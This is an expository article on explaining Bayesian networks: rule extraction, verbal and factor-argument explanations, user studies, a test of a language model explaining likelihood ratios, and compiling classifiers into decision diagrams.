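Printing the counts would be better. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, report that people, including psychologists who know statistics, give too much weight to how strong a pattern looks and too little to the number of cases behind it. They recommend phrases like "80 out of 100" instead of percentages, since people make fewer errors with frequencies. Their evidence comes from general psychology, not from experiments with machine-learned rules. Still, "tennis on 2 of 2 such days" is easy to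 print, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a universal rule.

### Incomes in the census

Hayes also tried the package on the Adult dataset, a common benchmark of about 32,500 US census records that includes whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. He removed records with missing values and dropped numerical columns such as age, which left nine variables.

When he let the software choose the arrows, income had no parents in the network. Only a variable with parents can appear after THEN, so no rule predicted income. The closest rule was IF income > $50,000 THEN husband, with a factor of 3.10, which means that about 76% of high earners in the data were husbands. The rule can't be reversed to predict a high income for every husband. Among husbands whose education ended with high school, the odds were 2.13 to 1 against a high income.

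That second figure comes from another network, for which Hayes forbade all arrows leading out of income. The software then made education and relationship (a person's role in the household) its parents, and rules about income appeared. The package's documentation notes that users seem to need constraints on the arrows to get useful rules about a chosen outcome. Here are six of the rules, with the factors converted into percentages:

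| Education | Relationship | Consequent | Confidence factor | Share above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | husband | $50,000 or less | 2.13 | 32% |
| High school | not in family | $50,000 or less | 20.97 | 5% |
| High school | other relative | $50,000 or less | 38.33 | 3% |
| Doctorate | husband | above $50,000 | 5.13 | 84% |
| Doctorate | not in family | above $50,000 | 1.23 | 55% |
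| Doctorate | other relative | above $50,000 | infinite | 100% |

At the low and high ends of education, the rules have the same consequent whatever a person's relationship status, and Hayes concludes that status makes no apparent difference to income there. The probabilities do differ. Among people with a high-school education, husbands were about twelve times as likely as "other relatives" to earn more than $50,000. The factors contain this information, but even Hayes, who wrote the package, left it out when he put the rules into words.

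The rules were more successful at exposing odd records. In the unconstrained network, relationship and gender were parents of marital status, and the list included these two rules:

- IF husband AND male THEN married, with a factor of 1,383.67
- IF husband AND female THEN married, with an infinite factor

Hayes looked at the records because of the second antecedent and found female husbands and male wives. He had worked with the dataset before but had never noticed them. The rules can't show whether they are data entry mistakes or unusual cases.

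The larger factor again has the weaker support. A ratio of 1,383.67 requires at least 4,154 records, while an infinite ratio can come from a single record. But this discovery was also possible because the package ignores counts. Kliegr and colleagues explain that many rule-learning programs require users to set a minimum number of supporting cases. A combination as rare as a female husband would probably fall below that minimum.

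### Reading the list instead of running the network

Reading such a list doesn't require running inference. This is an advantage because Gregory Cooper, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every network. Hayes has found the rules helpful in health informatics. He recommends them for finding near-certain outcomes inside an uncertain model, combinations that call for more data or an expert's advice, and errors in the records. All three uses involve inspecting a network, and the package has no function for classifying new cases with the rules.

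However, each rule describes only one table. Applied to the sprinkler network, the procedure would give nine rules, such as IF cloudy THEN rain, with a factor of 4, and IF sprinkler on AND no rain THEN wet grass, with a factor of 9. All nine run from parents to child. None has wet grass in its antecedent, so the rules don't help someone who sees wet grass and wants to know whether it rained. They also don't show that, when the grass is wet, learning that it rained makes the sprinkler a less likely cause. The nine rules address eight of the 107 valid questions about this network.

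Joining rules by hand is risky because the conclusion can be unlikely even when each step is more likely than not. Suppose the two-variable example has a third variable, U, with T as its parent, and U is 1 with probability 0.6 when T = 0 and 0.2 when T = 1. The surviving rules include IF X = 1 THEN T = 0 and IF T = 0 THEN U = 1, so a reader who knows that X = 1 would naturally conclude that U = 1. The network gives this a probability of only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44.

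Sepahvand, Alikhajeh and colleagues (2014), in *Generating Graphical Chain by Mutual Matching of Bayesian Network and Extracted Rules*, object that extracted rules ignore such chains between variables. They search for rules with a high probability for one target, then draw all of them together as labelled paths through the network. They demonstrate this on a well-known teaching example about lung disease, where the target is dyspnoea (shortness of breath). One of the paths combines "tuberculosis: yes" with "tuberculosis or lung cancer: no", which no patient can satisfy. The objection is sound, but drawing the rules together does not replace inference, because a path can combine labels from separate rules that are each possible only on their own.

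### Rules that look like causes

Sepahvand and colleagues also write that the conditions on this impossible path "will cause dyspnoea", but a confidence factor only measures how often two things go together. The wording of rules makes this mistake easy, since people often use "if … then" for causes and effects, as in "if you drop the glass, it will break". Hayes remarks about his first tennis network that playing tennis surely doesn't cause rain. Everyone understands weather well enough to spot that mistake, but few readers could spot a similar one in rules about the toxicity of silver particles.

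Furxhi and colleagues checked their network's arrows more carefully than most. The software had drawn an arrow from the particles' measured size to the dose, but experimenters choose the dose themselves, so experts removed this arrow and redirected others. The finished network yielded about 150 rules. Furxhi and colleagues write that such networks reveal "causal effect probabilities", but later concede that the field has no clear understanding of the causal relations between particle properties and harm. Yet the rules are meant to guide engineers towards safer particles, which only works if changing the properties would change the toxicity.

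Two of the published rules show the danger of reading one rule alone. Both concern lung cells and particles with the same five properties, including high crystallinity and a core 7 to 18 nanometres wide. One rule classes the particles as safe at doses of up to 58 parts per million, with an average probability of 0.81. The other classes them as very toxic at doses between 20 and 58 parts per million, with a probability of 0.87. The rules differ in the laboratory test used to measure how many cells survived. An engineer who saw only the first rule might well start making these particles without knowing that another test had classed them as very toxic at some of the same doses.

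## Describing a Bayesian network in words

Each rule read from a probability table describes one row, so the reader has to combine the rules. A description in words can reduce this work by summarizing a whole table in one sentence, or by using a few sentences to trace the effect of a piece of evidence from table to table to the variable of interest.

### The evidence, the model and the reasoning

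In *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, Lacave and Díez sort explanations by whether they explain the evidence, the model or the reasoning. Suppose someone looks at the sprinkler network after seeing wet grass.

- Explaining the evidence means finding the values of the other variables that best account for it. Here they are a cloudy sky, rain and no sprinkler, a combination with a probability of 0.324 / 0.6471 = 0.50 once the grass is wet.
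- Explaining the model means describing its variables, arrows and tables, for example by stating that clouds make rain more likely.
- Explaining the reasoning means showing how the network gets from an observation to an answer, such as why wet grass raises the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.71.

An explanation of the model is global because it holds for any evidence. The other two explanations are local because they depend on the particular evidence. If the observer also learns that the sprinkler is on, the best explanation of the evidence becomes a clear sky without rain, and the probability of rain falls to 0.32. The general rule that clouds make rain more likely does not change.

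Hennessy and colleagues note that a description of a Bayesian network helps developers find mistakes in it, while a doctor has little interest in how the network works and wants to know what the findings imply for a patient.

### Signs instead of numbers

The simplest sentence about a model is a qualitative influence statement: "higher X makes higher Y more likely". It has an exact meaning. Let X be a parent of Y, and let z stand for any combination of values of Y's other parents. X has a positive influence on Y if, for every pair of values x′ > x, every threshold y and every z,

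P(Y ≥ y | X = x′, z) ≥ P(Y ≥ y | X = x, z)

For a negative influence, the second inequality sign is reversed. If the direction depends on z, the influence has no definite sign.

For true-or-false variables, "true" counts as the higher value, so we only need to compare the probabilities of "true". Rain has a positive influence on wet grass because it raises the probability of wet grass from 0.9 to 0.99 when the sprinkler is on, and from 0 to 0.9 when it is off. In the staircase lamp example, neither switch's influence has a consistent sign, because moving one switch up turns the lamp on if the other switch is down and off if the other switch is up.

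Signs can reveal something that rules read from tables hide. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, show a small teaching network in which pollution and smoking are the parents of lung cancer:

| Pollution | Smoker | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| high | yes | 0.05 |
| high | no | 0.02 |
| low | yes | 0.03 |
| low | no | 0.001 |

Cancer is unlikely in every row, so the method from the previous section would produce four rules that all end in "no cancer". A reader might conclude that smoking makes no difference. The sign of smoking is positive because smokers have a higher probability of cancer at both levels of pollution, but it doesn't show that smoking makes cancer 30 times as likely when pollution is low and only 2.5 times as likely when it is high.

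Signs also combine. Along a path they multiply like positive and negative numbers, and where several paths meet, the total has a definite sign only if the paths agree. In the sprinkler network, clouds influence the grass along two paths:

- clouds → rain → wet grass: (+) × (+) = +
- clouds → sprinkler → wet grass: (−) × (+) = −

No method that uses only signs can determine the total effect of clouds on wet grass. According to the tables, clouds raise the probability of wet grass from 0.549 to 0.745. But if the sprinkler were on for 90% of clear days instead of 50%, clouds would lower that probability from 0.844 to 0.745, although every sign would stay the same.

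The signs of single arrows also can't show that two causes compete to explain an effect. For the sprinkler S, rain R and wet grass W, that requires a condition on both parents together:

P(W | S, R) × P(W | no S, no R) < P(W | S, no R) × P(W | no S, R)

The left side is 0.99 × 0 = 0 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Therefore, if we know the state of the sky and that the grass is wet, learning that it rained makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on.

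### What Elvira and BARD put into words

Elvira is a program for building and explaining Bayesian networks. In *Explanation of Bayesian Networks and Influence Diagrams in Elvira*, Lacave, Luque and Díez (2007) give three reasons for such explanations: finding errors in a model, overcoming users' reluctance to accept its advice, and teaching. Elvira describes individual variables in words but shows the links between them and the chains of reasoning mainly as graphics. Hennessy and colleagues call its text rudimentary and say its developers wanted more natural language and a dialogue with the user, which the technology of the time could not provide.

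BARD, a later system for groups who build a network together, describes much more in words. Before anyone enters evidence, it gives the probabilities of the target variables. Once evidence is entered, it describes the evidence and how the probabilities have changed. A user can also ask for a longer report, which covers the structure of the model, the relations between the targets, how reliable and biased the sources of evidence are, and how much each item of evidence affects each hypothesis. The description of the structure is global, but the account of how the probabilities changed applies only to the evidence entered.

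Most systems that describe Bayesian networks in words fill in sentence templates. Hennessy and colleagues object that these templates are usually in the present tense, which is confusing when the observations come from different times.

### Following evidence to a target

Explaining the reasoning is harder. Luque and Díez, in *Decision analysis with influence diagrams using Elvira's explanation facilities*, attribute this to inference that "seems to have little relation with human thinking". Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, proposed a way to break the inference into short arguments. Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) developed and tested it in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*. A factor argument is a part of the network through which evidence flows from one or more observations to a target without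 looping.

An example in *A framework to explain Bayesian models* uses the teaching network about lung disease, which has eight variables. A patient has an abnormal X-ray and bronchitis but no tuberculosis, and the target is lung cancer. Its probability before any observation is 5.5%. The program finds two arguments:

- The abnormal X-ray suggests tuberculosis or cancer. Since the patient doesn't have tuberculosis, this suggests lung cancer.
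- The bronchitis suggests that the patient smokes, which makes lung cancer more likely.

At each step, the program takes a probability table and the evidence that has arrived so far, and computes the effect on each value of the next variable:

effect = sum of (table entries × incoming evidence) / sum of table entries

Both sums run over all the other variables in the table. The division removes what the table would contribute without any evidence.

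The X-ray's parent is a variable called "tuberculosis or cancer". X-rays are abnormal for 98% of patients with either disease and 5% of those with neither, so an abnormal X-ray multiplies the odds of having one of these diseases by 0.98 / 0.05 = 19.6. If tuberculosis is ruled out, only lung cancer remains, so an abnormal X-ray multiplies the odds of lung cancer by the same factor.

The strength of an argument is the natural logarithm of this factor, here 2.98. (If the target has more than two values, the program compares the effect on one value with the average effect on the others.) The same calculation gives a word for each step:

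| Evidence | Conclusion | Odds multiplied by | Logarithm | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abnormal X-ray | tuberculosis or cancer | 19.6 | 2.98 | strongly |
| the above, and no tuberculosis | lung cancer | 19.6 | 2.98 | strongly |
| bronchitis | smoker | 2 | 0.69 | moderately |
| the above | lung cancer | 1.29 | 0.26 | weakly |

"Certainly" means a logarithm above 10, "strongly" 1 to 10, "moderately" 0.5 to 1, "weakly" 0.1 to 0.5, and "tenuously" below 0.1.

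Sentence templates then turn each step into text, with a verb that depends on the direction of the arrow. If the step goes from parent to child, the text says that the parent "causes" the conclusion, and if it goes from child to parent, that the child "is evidence" for it. This wording can lead readers to infer causation wrongly, as can rules read from tables.

### Joint and separate arguments

The program has to decide whether to present two pieces of evidence together. It treats two arguments as independent if their combined effect equals the product of their separate effects.

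Sevilla and colleagues illustrate a failure of independence with two fair coins, A and B, and a variable C that is true only if both land heads. The odds of C start at 1 to 3, and heads on either coin alone multiplies them by 3. Treating the two results separately would multiply the odds by 9 and give C a probability of 75%, but two heads make C certain. An explanation must therefore mention both coins in one argument. By contrast, *A framework to explain Bayesian models* treats the two paths from clouds to wet grass, through rain and through the sprinkler, as separate mechanisms. They would belong together if the grass were so absorbent that it got wet only with both rain and the sprinkler.

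Exact independence is rare, so the program tolerates small differences. It lists the paths from each observation to the target, joins those whose effects interact too much, and sorts the resulting arguments by strength. A reader normally sees only the strongest few.

### How closely the arguments follow the network

In the lung example, multiplying the initial odds of cancer by 19.6 and 1.29 gives a probability of 60%, which is exactly the network's answer. The match is partly luck, because the formula gives equal weight to all values of any variable the program has no evidence about. Equal weighting is accurate for smoking, since half the patients in this network smoke, but not for tuberculosis, which only about 1% have. If the abnormal X-ray were the only finding, the formula would multiply the odds of lung cancer by 1.9 and give a probability of 10%, while the network gives 49%. The text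 would then describe strong evidence as moderate.

Sevilla and colleagues compared the arguments with message passing, a standard method of inference, on seven networks with 5 to 37 variables. They asked 200 random questions about each network. The average error was between 7 and 14 percentage points, although the two methods ranked the probabilities similarly, with a correlation of at least 0.92. The arguments usually give the right direction of a change, but they aren't reliable for its size. The computing time also grows quickly, so Sevilla and colleagues recommend the method only for networks of up to about 20 variables.

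### Clinicians, engineers and the public

Evangelia Kyrimi and colleagues showed 16 medical experts explanations of a network that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot properly. For each prediction, the program lists the important findings, the intermediate variables through which they act, and their effect on those variables. Hennessy and colleagues report that opinions were mixed. The study showed that the explanations were clear, resembled clinical reasoning and affected the clinicians' assessments. It did not show an effect on their trust in the model, but a group of 16 is too small to rule out a modest one. More trust isn't always desirable, since a good explanation of a wrong prediction should reduce it.

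Sevilla and colleagues then compared factor arguments with Kyrimi's method and with a plain statement of the probabilities before and after the evidence. They describe this as an evaluation in the medical domain, but only the network was medical. The 25 participants were professional contacts who worked in computer science and engineering. Each saw two of three scenarios about lung disease, with all three types of explanation, and rated them from 1 to 5. After dropping four people who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it, Sevilla and colleagues found:

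| Explanation | Easy to follow | Helped understanding | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities before and after | 3.63 | 3.24 | 9 |
| Kyrimi's method | 2.93 | 3.15 | 5 |
| Factor arguments | 3.83 | 4.10 | 27 |

The difference in understanding is statistically significant, but factor arguments were not significantly easier to follow than the plain probabilities. All these figures are based on participants' opinions, and nobody checked whether the participants had understood the reasoning. Some complained of too much detail.

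Babakov and colleagues tested factor arguments with 124 members of the general public. After an introduction and a five-question quiz, each person saw a prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with one. Most agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust.

The evidence is weaker than the size of the study suggests. The study had no comparison group, and participants answered different questions before and after the explanation, so the ratings can't measure an improvement. Babakov and colleagues also analysed only 88 of the 124 participants. They left out 25 people who had scored below 4 in the quiz, who most needed a clear explanation. Only 65% of all participants could pick out an example of a variable in a network in the quiz.

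*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a better test. The study also had 124 participants, but it scored their answers and included a group without explanations. Other groups got text, coloured and animated diagrams, or both. One text explains how using a sunscreen affects the probability of a fictional skin disease. Using the sunscreen is evidence of a visit to a certain beach, which raises the probability by 32 percentage points, while the sunscreen's direct effect lowers it by 4. The total is a rise of 28 points, but the signs of the two effects alone would not show whether the probability rises or falls.

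Text alone multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 10 for questions about the effect of a finding, and by about 4 for questions about paths or findings that interact. However, the texts stated the answers to these questions almost word for word. When participants had to work out the effect of a new finding, no type of explanation detectably helped. The explanations helped participants find facts about the network's reasoning, but there is no sign that participants learned to reason with the network.

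People sometimes prefer a diagram to a description in words. In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021), 20 people compared several explanation methods. Eleven said the network diagram gave the most insight, and only three chose the natural-language explanation.

### What "likely" leaves out

In the car accident study, the display showed the probability of severe damage rising from 12.8% to 55.3%, but the text beside it described the evidence as "weakly" raising that probability. Several participants noticed such mismatches. Babakov and colleagues explain that the words describe one argument at a time, while the display shows the combined effect of all the evidence. Both were correct, but readers had no way to reconcile them.

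The words are also vague. Because "strongly" covers logarithms from 1 to 10, it can mean that the odds have almost tripled or are 22,000 times higher. If the probability of a disease starts at 5.5%, "strongly more likely" could mean anything from 14% to 99.9%.

Different systems also use similar words for different quantities. Nyberg and colleagues measure changes in percentage points and call a change of 4 points "slight". A rise from 1% to 5% would be slight on their scale, but it multiplies the odds by 5.2, which Sevilla and colleagues would call strong.

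Readers may also mistake "more likely" for "likely". In the network about pollution and smoking, smoking makes cancer more likely, but at least 95% of smokers don't have it.

Fixed definitions for words like "likely" help, but the imprecision grows when a reader combines statements. Nyberg and colleagues' scale resembles a standard for US intelligence analysts, which defines "likely" as 55% to 80%. Suppose A is likely, and B is likely if A is true. The probability that both are true could be anywhere from 0.30 (0.55 × 0.55), which is "unlikely" under the same standard, to 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8).

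A program can easily print both words and numbers, as in "strongly more likely (5.5% to 53%)". Hennessy and colleagues argue that printing only numbers makes explanations less acceptable to users, but the participants in the car accident study asked for more precise values.

### Explanations by a language model

Language models can write more varied text than fixed sentences allow, and they can answer follow-up questions. *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios* (Keppens, August 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on four small networks about crimes. The model had to explain the likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence, with guilt and innocence as the two hypotheses.

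Keppens first gave GPT-5.4 the complete network and let it do the calculations itself, 100 times for each case. Most answers were correct, but it made serious errors in two cases.

In one case, investigators have already found a trace on the suspect that matches the victim, and they now find a trace on the victim that matches the suspect. The correct ratio for the new trace is about 18. Nearly half of the runs gave about 390, which would be correct if nobody had found the earlier trace. GPT-5.4 had ignored the earlier trace, and in a typical answer it argued fluently but wrongly that this trace made no difference, which makes the error hard for a reader to detect. The earlier trace makes contact between the two people more probable even if the suspect is innocent, so the new trace is less informative.

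In the other case, a juror learns of a defendant's previous offences after a verdict of not guilty. In this network, the offences then slightly favour innocence, with a ratio of 0.66, but four runs gave 1.21, which would favour guilt.

Keppens then put the exact probabilities and the ratio into the prompt and told GPT-5.4 not to recalculate them. All the ratios were correct in a repeat of the experiment. The original error rates may be out of date because OpenAI has since released stronger models, but supplying the exact figures takes little effort and avoids relying on the model's arithmetic.

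GPT-5.4 could report the correct numbers without giving a useful explanation. In the juror example, it mainly restated that previous offences were less probable under guilt (0.11) than under innocence (0.17). When Keppens added intermediate results from message passing, GPT-5.4 often gave the actual reason, which is that the defendant had been charged, and if hard evidence doesn't account for the charge, previous offences become a more probable explanation for it. Keppens checked the ratios over 100 runs but judged the explanations from selected examples, so the perfect score applies only to the numbers.

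## What a rule set needs before it can produce outputs

An executable rule set consists of rules and a procedure that gives an output for every input without consulting the original model. Without such a procedure, the rules are only a textual summary, and a reader can understand every sentence of it but still be unable to work out the network's output for a new case. For example, "IF age > 60 AND smoker THEN high" describes only part of a model's behaviour, but adding "otherwise low" lets a user classify any patient.

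### Four conditions

A rule set is executable if it meets four conditions:

1. A user can check every antecedent on any input, using only the input.
2. Every consequent is a possible value of the output that the user wants.
3. Every input satisfies at least one rule or falls under a default.
4. If an input satisfies rules with different consequents, a fixed procedure settles on one output.

Cavalcante and Rocha's rules for classifying papers fail the first condition, because checking whether a word belongs to a paper's abductive explanation requires the model. The census rule IF income > $50,000 THEN husband fails the second for anyone who wants to predict income. "Smoking makes cancer more likely" also fails the second, because "more likely" doesn't determine whether to classify a patient as having cancer.

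The textbook chapter *Rule Learning in a Nutshell* calls a rule set complete if it covers all the training examples and consistent if it predicts the correct class for all of them. Neither property guarantees anything about new cases. The five local rules for the ten patients covered every patient and always agreed with the network, but they left gaps and conflicts for new patients.

Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, sets a stricter standard. A classifier is a set of logical formulas, one for each class, and every possible input must satisfy exactly one of them. In one example, three features with three values each give 27 possible inputs, and the formulas for the three classes hold for 20, 3 and 4 of them. Rules that meet this standard need neither a default nor a procedure for resolving conflicts.

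Conflicts between rules are harder to handle than gaps, which a default can easily fill, because the choice of procedure changes the output. Among those local rules, a 57-year-old non-smoker satisfies both IF non-smoker THEN low, which covers four of the ten patients, and IF age is 55 to 60 THEN high, which covers one. The output is "low" if the broader rule takes priority and "high" if the narrower one does. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) explains that the rule learner CN2-unordered takes a weighted average of the matching rules' probabilities. Weighting by the number of patients each rule covers would give "high" a probability of 1/5, so the output would be "low".

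Ranking the rules also makes them harder to read. A higher-ranked rule can override a lower one wherever they overlap, so the reader can't interpret the lower rule on its own. Ordered lists have the same problem, but they mark it with the word ELSE. Lazy associative classification instead learns new rules for each case it classifies, which avoids conflicts across the whole input space but leaves no global rule set to read.

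### Missing procedure or missing information

According to the documentation for Hayes's package, users can't currently classify cases directly with the extracted rules. In *Extracting Interpretable Rules from Bayesian Networks in Python*, Hayes writes that adding this feature would be "fairly straightforward". The package's home page, *bn-rule-extraction*, nevertheless describes the output as "decision lists", a term that normally means ordered rules that return an answer.

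How easy it would be to make a rule set classify depends on why it can't already. Sometimes the rules contain everything necessary, but nobody has written the procedure for applying them. In other cases, the extraction has discarded numbers that the answer depends on, and the only way to get them back is from the network. Hayes's tennis rules include an example of each.

### Predicting tennis from outlook and wind

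The rules with outlook and wind in their antecedents need little more to produce outputs. Anyone can observe the outlook and wind, and the consequents, "tennis" and "no tennis", can serve as the outputs. Three outlooks and two wind strengths make six combinations, and each has a rule. A classifier can ignore the three rules about humidity that are also in the list. It only needs a way to break the tie between two opposite rules on sunny days with strong wind.

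On the 14 days that the University of Vermont's *Decision trees* lists, the rules are right 11 times, wrong once and tied twice. People played tennis on one of the tied days and not on the other, so always breaking ties with the same answer, whether "tennis" or "no tennis", gets one of them right, for a total of 12. The total is 13 only if either answer counts as correct on both tied days.

These figures measure accuracy. Fidelity is perfect apart from the tie, because once outlook and wind are known, no other variable in this network affects tennis. Where the rules tie, the network also gives a probability of exactly one half.

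Even 12 out of 14 overstates how well the rules predict new days, because the tables come from the same 14 days. When the tables are recalculated each time without the day to be predicted, the rules get 9 days right and 3 wrong, with 2 ties. That is 9 to 11 correct, depending on the tie-break, compared with 9 for answering "tennis" every day.

The rules don't apply if a user knows the wind but not the outlook. The user can still calculate an answer from the probabilities of the three outlooks, which the package also prints, but this takes more than matching rules. With strong wind, the chance of tennis is about 0.36 × 0.5 for sun, plus 0.29 × 1 for overcast, plus 0.36 × 0 for rain, or 0.47.

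### Predicting tennis from rules about the weather

The rules that predict the weather from tennis fail the first two conditions, because their antecedents contain what the user wants to predict. Bayes' theorem can reverse them. The factor of 4 for high humidity on days without tennis corresponds to a probability of 0.8. The factor of 2 for normal humidity on tennis days corresponds to 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for high humidity. The same conversion gives weak wind a probability of 2/3 on tennis days and 0.4 on other days.

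In this network, the weather variables are independent of each other once one knows whether people played. For a day with high humidity and weak wind, one can therefore multiply the probabilities, starting from the printed 0.64 for tennis and 0.36 for no tennis:

tennis: 0.64 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.142

no tennis: 0.36 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.115

P(tennis | high humidity, weak wind) = 0.142 / (0.142 + 0.115) = 0.55

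The exact starting values, 9/14 and 5/14, give 0.56. Only the procedure was missing, and the answer is "tennis".

The calculation fails when the user also knows that the day is sunny. The list gives the probability of sun on days without tennis, which is 0.6, but it has no outlook rule for tennis days. Since Hayes's printed lists include only factors of at least 1, a reader can infer that no outlook reached a probability of one half on tennis days. The probability of sun on those days could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so the chance of tennis could be anywhere from 0 to 0.51. The network gives a chance of 0.32. A reader who also knew that there were nine tennis days could infer that at most four were sunny, which is just enough to keep the chance of tennis below one half.

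Even that would not help on an overcast day, because the list doesn't show how often days without tennis were overcast. The chance of tennis could be anywhere from 0 to 1, although the network gives it as 1. The package would have to print all 20 rules, one for each weather value with and without tennis. The list would then contain every number in the network, and classifying with it would amount to running the network. Hayes's "fairly straightforward" is accurate for the outlook-and-wind rules, but to make the weather rules executable, the package must also stop discarding rules.

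### Learning rules that can already predict

Bayesian Rule Learning avoids both problems by learning a network for only one target, with every other variable a parent of that target. The rules come from the target's table, so they all predict the target and cover every combination of its parents' values exactly once.

The program starts with a target that has no parents and adds one parent at a time, as long as this raises a score. It keeps up to 1,000 candidate networks, so it can follow several promising combinations. The score is the probability of the recorded target values, averaged over all possible entries in the table. If the target has two values, each combination of the parents' values contributes

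a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!

where a and b are the numbers of training cases with each value of the target. The score is the product of these contributions. In the tennis data, for example, sunny days with strong wind contribute 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6. Scores for some possible sets of parents are:

| Parents of tennis | Rules | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1/30,030 |
| wind | 2 | 1/35,280 |
| outlook | 3 | 1/18,000 |
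| outlook, wind | 6 | 1/7,776 |
| outlook, humidity, wind | 12 | 1/9,216 |

Wind lowers the score as the only parent but raises it when outlook is already a parent. Adding humidity as a third parent would make the rules correct for all 14 days, but it lowers the score because most of the twelve rules would each be based on a single day. Outlook and wind have the highest score of any set of parents, tied with outlook and humidity.

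To classify a new case, the program finds the one rule that applies and outputs the more probable value. Lustgarten and colleagues explain that a tie goes to the more common class. Every rule that matches no training case is tied, because adding one to both counts gives it even odds. In the kidney data, 534 of the 606 samples were tumours, so the seven rules without any samples would all output "tumour" by default, even though they look like the other rules.

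To keep added parents from multiplying the rules, Lustgarten and colleagues introduced a version in 2017 that builds a decision tree instead of a full table. It can add a test to one branch without adding it to the others. On the tennis data, a tree can start with outlook, then check humidity only on sunny days and wind only on rainy days:

- IF overcast THEN tennis
- IF sunny AND high humidity THEN no tennis
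- IF sunny AND normal humidity THEN tennis
- IF rain AND strong wind THEN no tennis
- IF rain AND weak wind THEN tennis

These five rules get all 14 days right. Their score is 1/720, more than ten times that of the best full table. A full table with the same three parents needs twelve rules. For the kidney data, the new version learned seven rules with three genes, while a full table would have needed 24. One of the seven still matched no samples.

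Lustgarten and colleagues compared the two versions with C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, on ten datasets for diagnosing cancer from gene activity. Each dataset had 36 to 249 patients and more than 5,000 genes. All results come from cases not used in training. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random one without it.

| Method | Mean rules | Median rules | Accuracy | AUC |
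|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 53.61 | 16.2 | 81.3% | 0.758 |
| Local structure (tree) | 5.76 | 4.85 | 81.9% | 0.775 |
| C4.5 | 4.77 | 4.0 | 81.5% | 0.751 |

The differences in accuracy are far smaller than the standard errors, which are almost four percentage points. Local structure shortened the rule sets without visibly reducing accuracy. One dataset, which needed 307 rules with full tables, inflates the mean reduction, but the median number of rules still fell by more than two thirds.

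The accuracy is modest. Always choosing the more common diagnosis would be right in 73% of cases on average and would beat all three methods on three of the ten datasets.

Lustgarten and colleagues also report that C4.5 needed almost twice as many genes as their new version, 8.49 against 4.37, but the figure for C4.5 can't be right. On one dataset, they list two rules and three genes for C4.5. Each rule is a leaf of the tree, and a tree with two leaves has only one test, so it can use only one gene. The reported gene counts closely match the total number of tests and leaves in each tree. C4.5 averaged 4.77 rules, so it can't have used more than 3.77 genes on average, which is fewer than the new version used.

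### Compiling a network into a decision diagram

Bayesian Rule Learning produces its own network. Someone who already has a network can instead work out its answer to every possible input, which is easy to do by hand if the network is small. In the sprinkler network, for example, the target can be rain and the evidence can be the states of the grass and the sprinkler. Rain is the more probable answer for only one of the four combinations of evidence, so this complete rule set matches the network on all four: IF the grass is wet AND the sprinkler is off THEN rain; otherwise no rain.

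Thirty true-or-false features have about a billion combinations, too many to list. In *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2003), Chan and Darwiche showed how to avoid listing them for naive Bayes classifiers, where the class is the only parent of every feature. Their program compiles the classifier into a decision diagram. Like a decision tree, the diagram consists of tests that lead to other tests or to an answer, but several branches can lead to the same test.

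Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, give a small example about university admissions. The classifier starts with a probability of admission of 0.3, or odds of 0.43, and each feature multiplies the odds:

| Feature | Odds multiplied by, if yes | Odds multiplied by, if no |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 9.6 | 0.044 |
| First-time applicant | 3.5 | 0.375 |
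| Passed entrance exam | 2.67 | 0.71 |
| Good grades | 8.8 | 0.034 |

The answer is "admit" if the final probability is at least 0.5, which means odds of at least 1. An applicant with work experience and good grades, but neither of the other two features, has odds of 9.6 and a probability of 0.91. The classifier admits six of the 16 possible applicants. With the features in the order of the table, the diagram has six tests:

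| Test | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work experience? | test 2 | test 3 |
| 2 | First-time applicant? | test 4 | test 6 |
| 3 | First-time applicant? | test 5 | reject |
| 4 | Passed exam? | admit | test 6 |
| 5 | Passed exam? | test 6 | reject |
| 6 | Good grades? | admit | reject |

Three branches meet at test 6. Applicants who reach it have one of four combinations of the first three features, with odds of 0.18, 1.1, 4.1 or 10.2. Good grades raise any odds of 0.113 or more to at least 1, and poor grades lower any odds below 29.7 to less than 1. Grades alone therefore decide all four cases, so one test is enough. Chan and Darwiche's program calculates such an interval of odds for every test it creates. When it reaches a new combination of features, it reuses an existing test if that test's interval contains the current odds.

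The diagram contains nine paths, each of which is a rule, and every applicant follows exactly one. The same decisions also fit into three rules and a default:

- IF work experience AND good grades THEN admit
- IF work experience AND first-time applicant AND passed exam THEN admit
- IF first-time applicant AND passed exam AND good grades THEN admit
- otherwise reject

These rules overlap, since an applicant with all four features satisfies the first three lines, but they can't conflict because all three have the same consequent. Both versions match the network's output for every applicant, so their fidelity is 1 under any weighting of the inputs.

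### How large the diagrams become

Merging keeps diagrams much smaller than a list of all inputs. Near the top, few combinations of answers are possible. Near the bottom, few features remain, so there are few different ways to finish the classification. The diagram is widest around the middle, and for n true-or-false features its size grows at most in proportion to 2^(n/2), instead of 2ⁿ for the full list. Chan and Darwiche compiled classifiers trained on several standard datasets:

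| Dataset | Features | Possible inputs | Points in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 19,683 | 58 |
| Votes in the US Congress | 16 | 65,536 | 396 |
| Chess endgames | 36 | about 10¹¹ | 59,905 |
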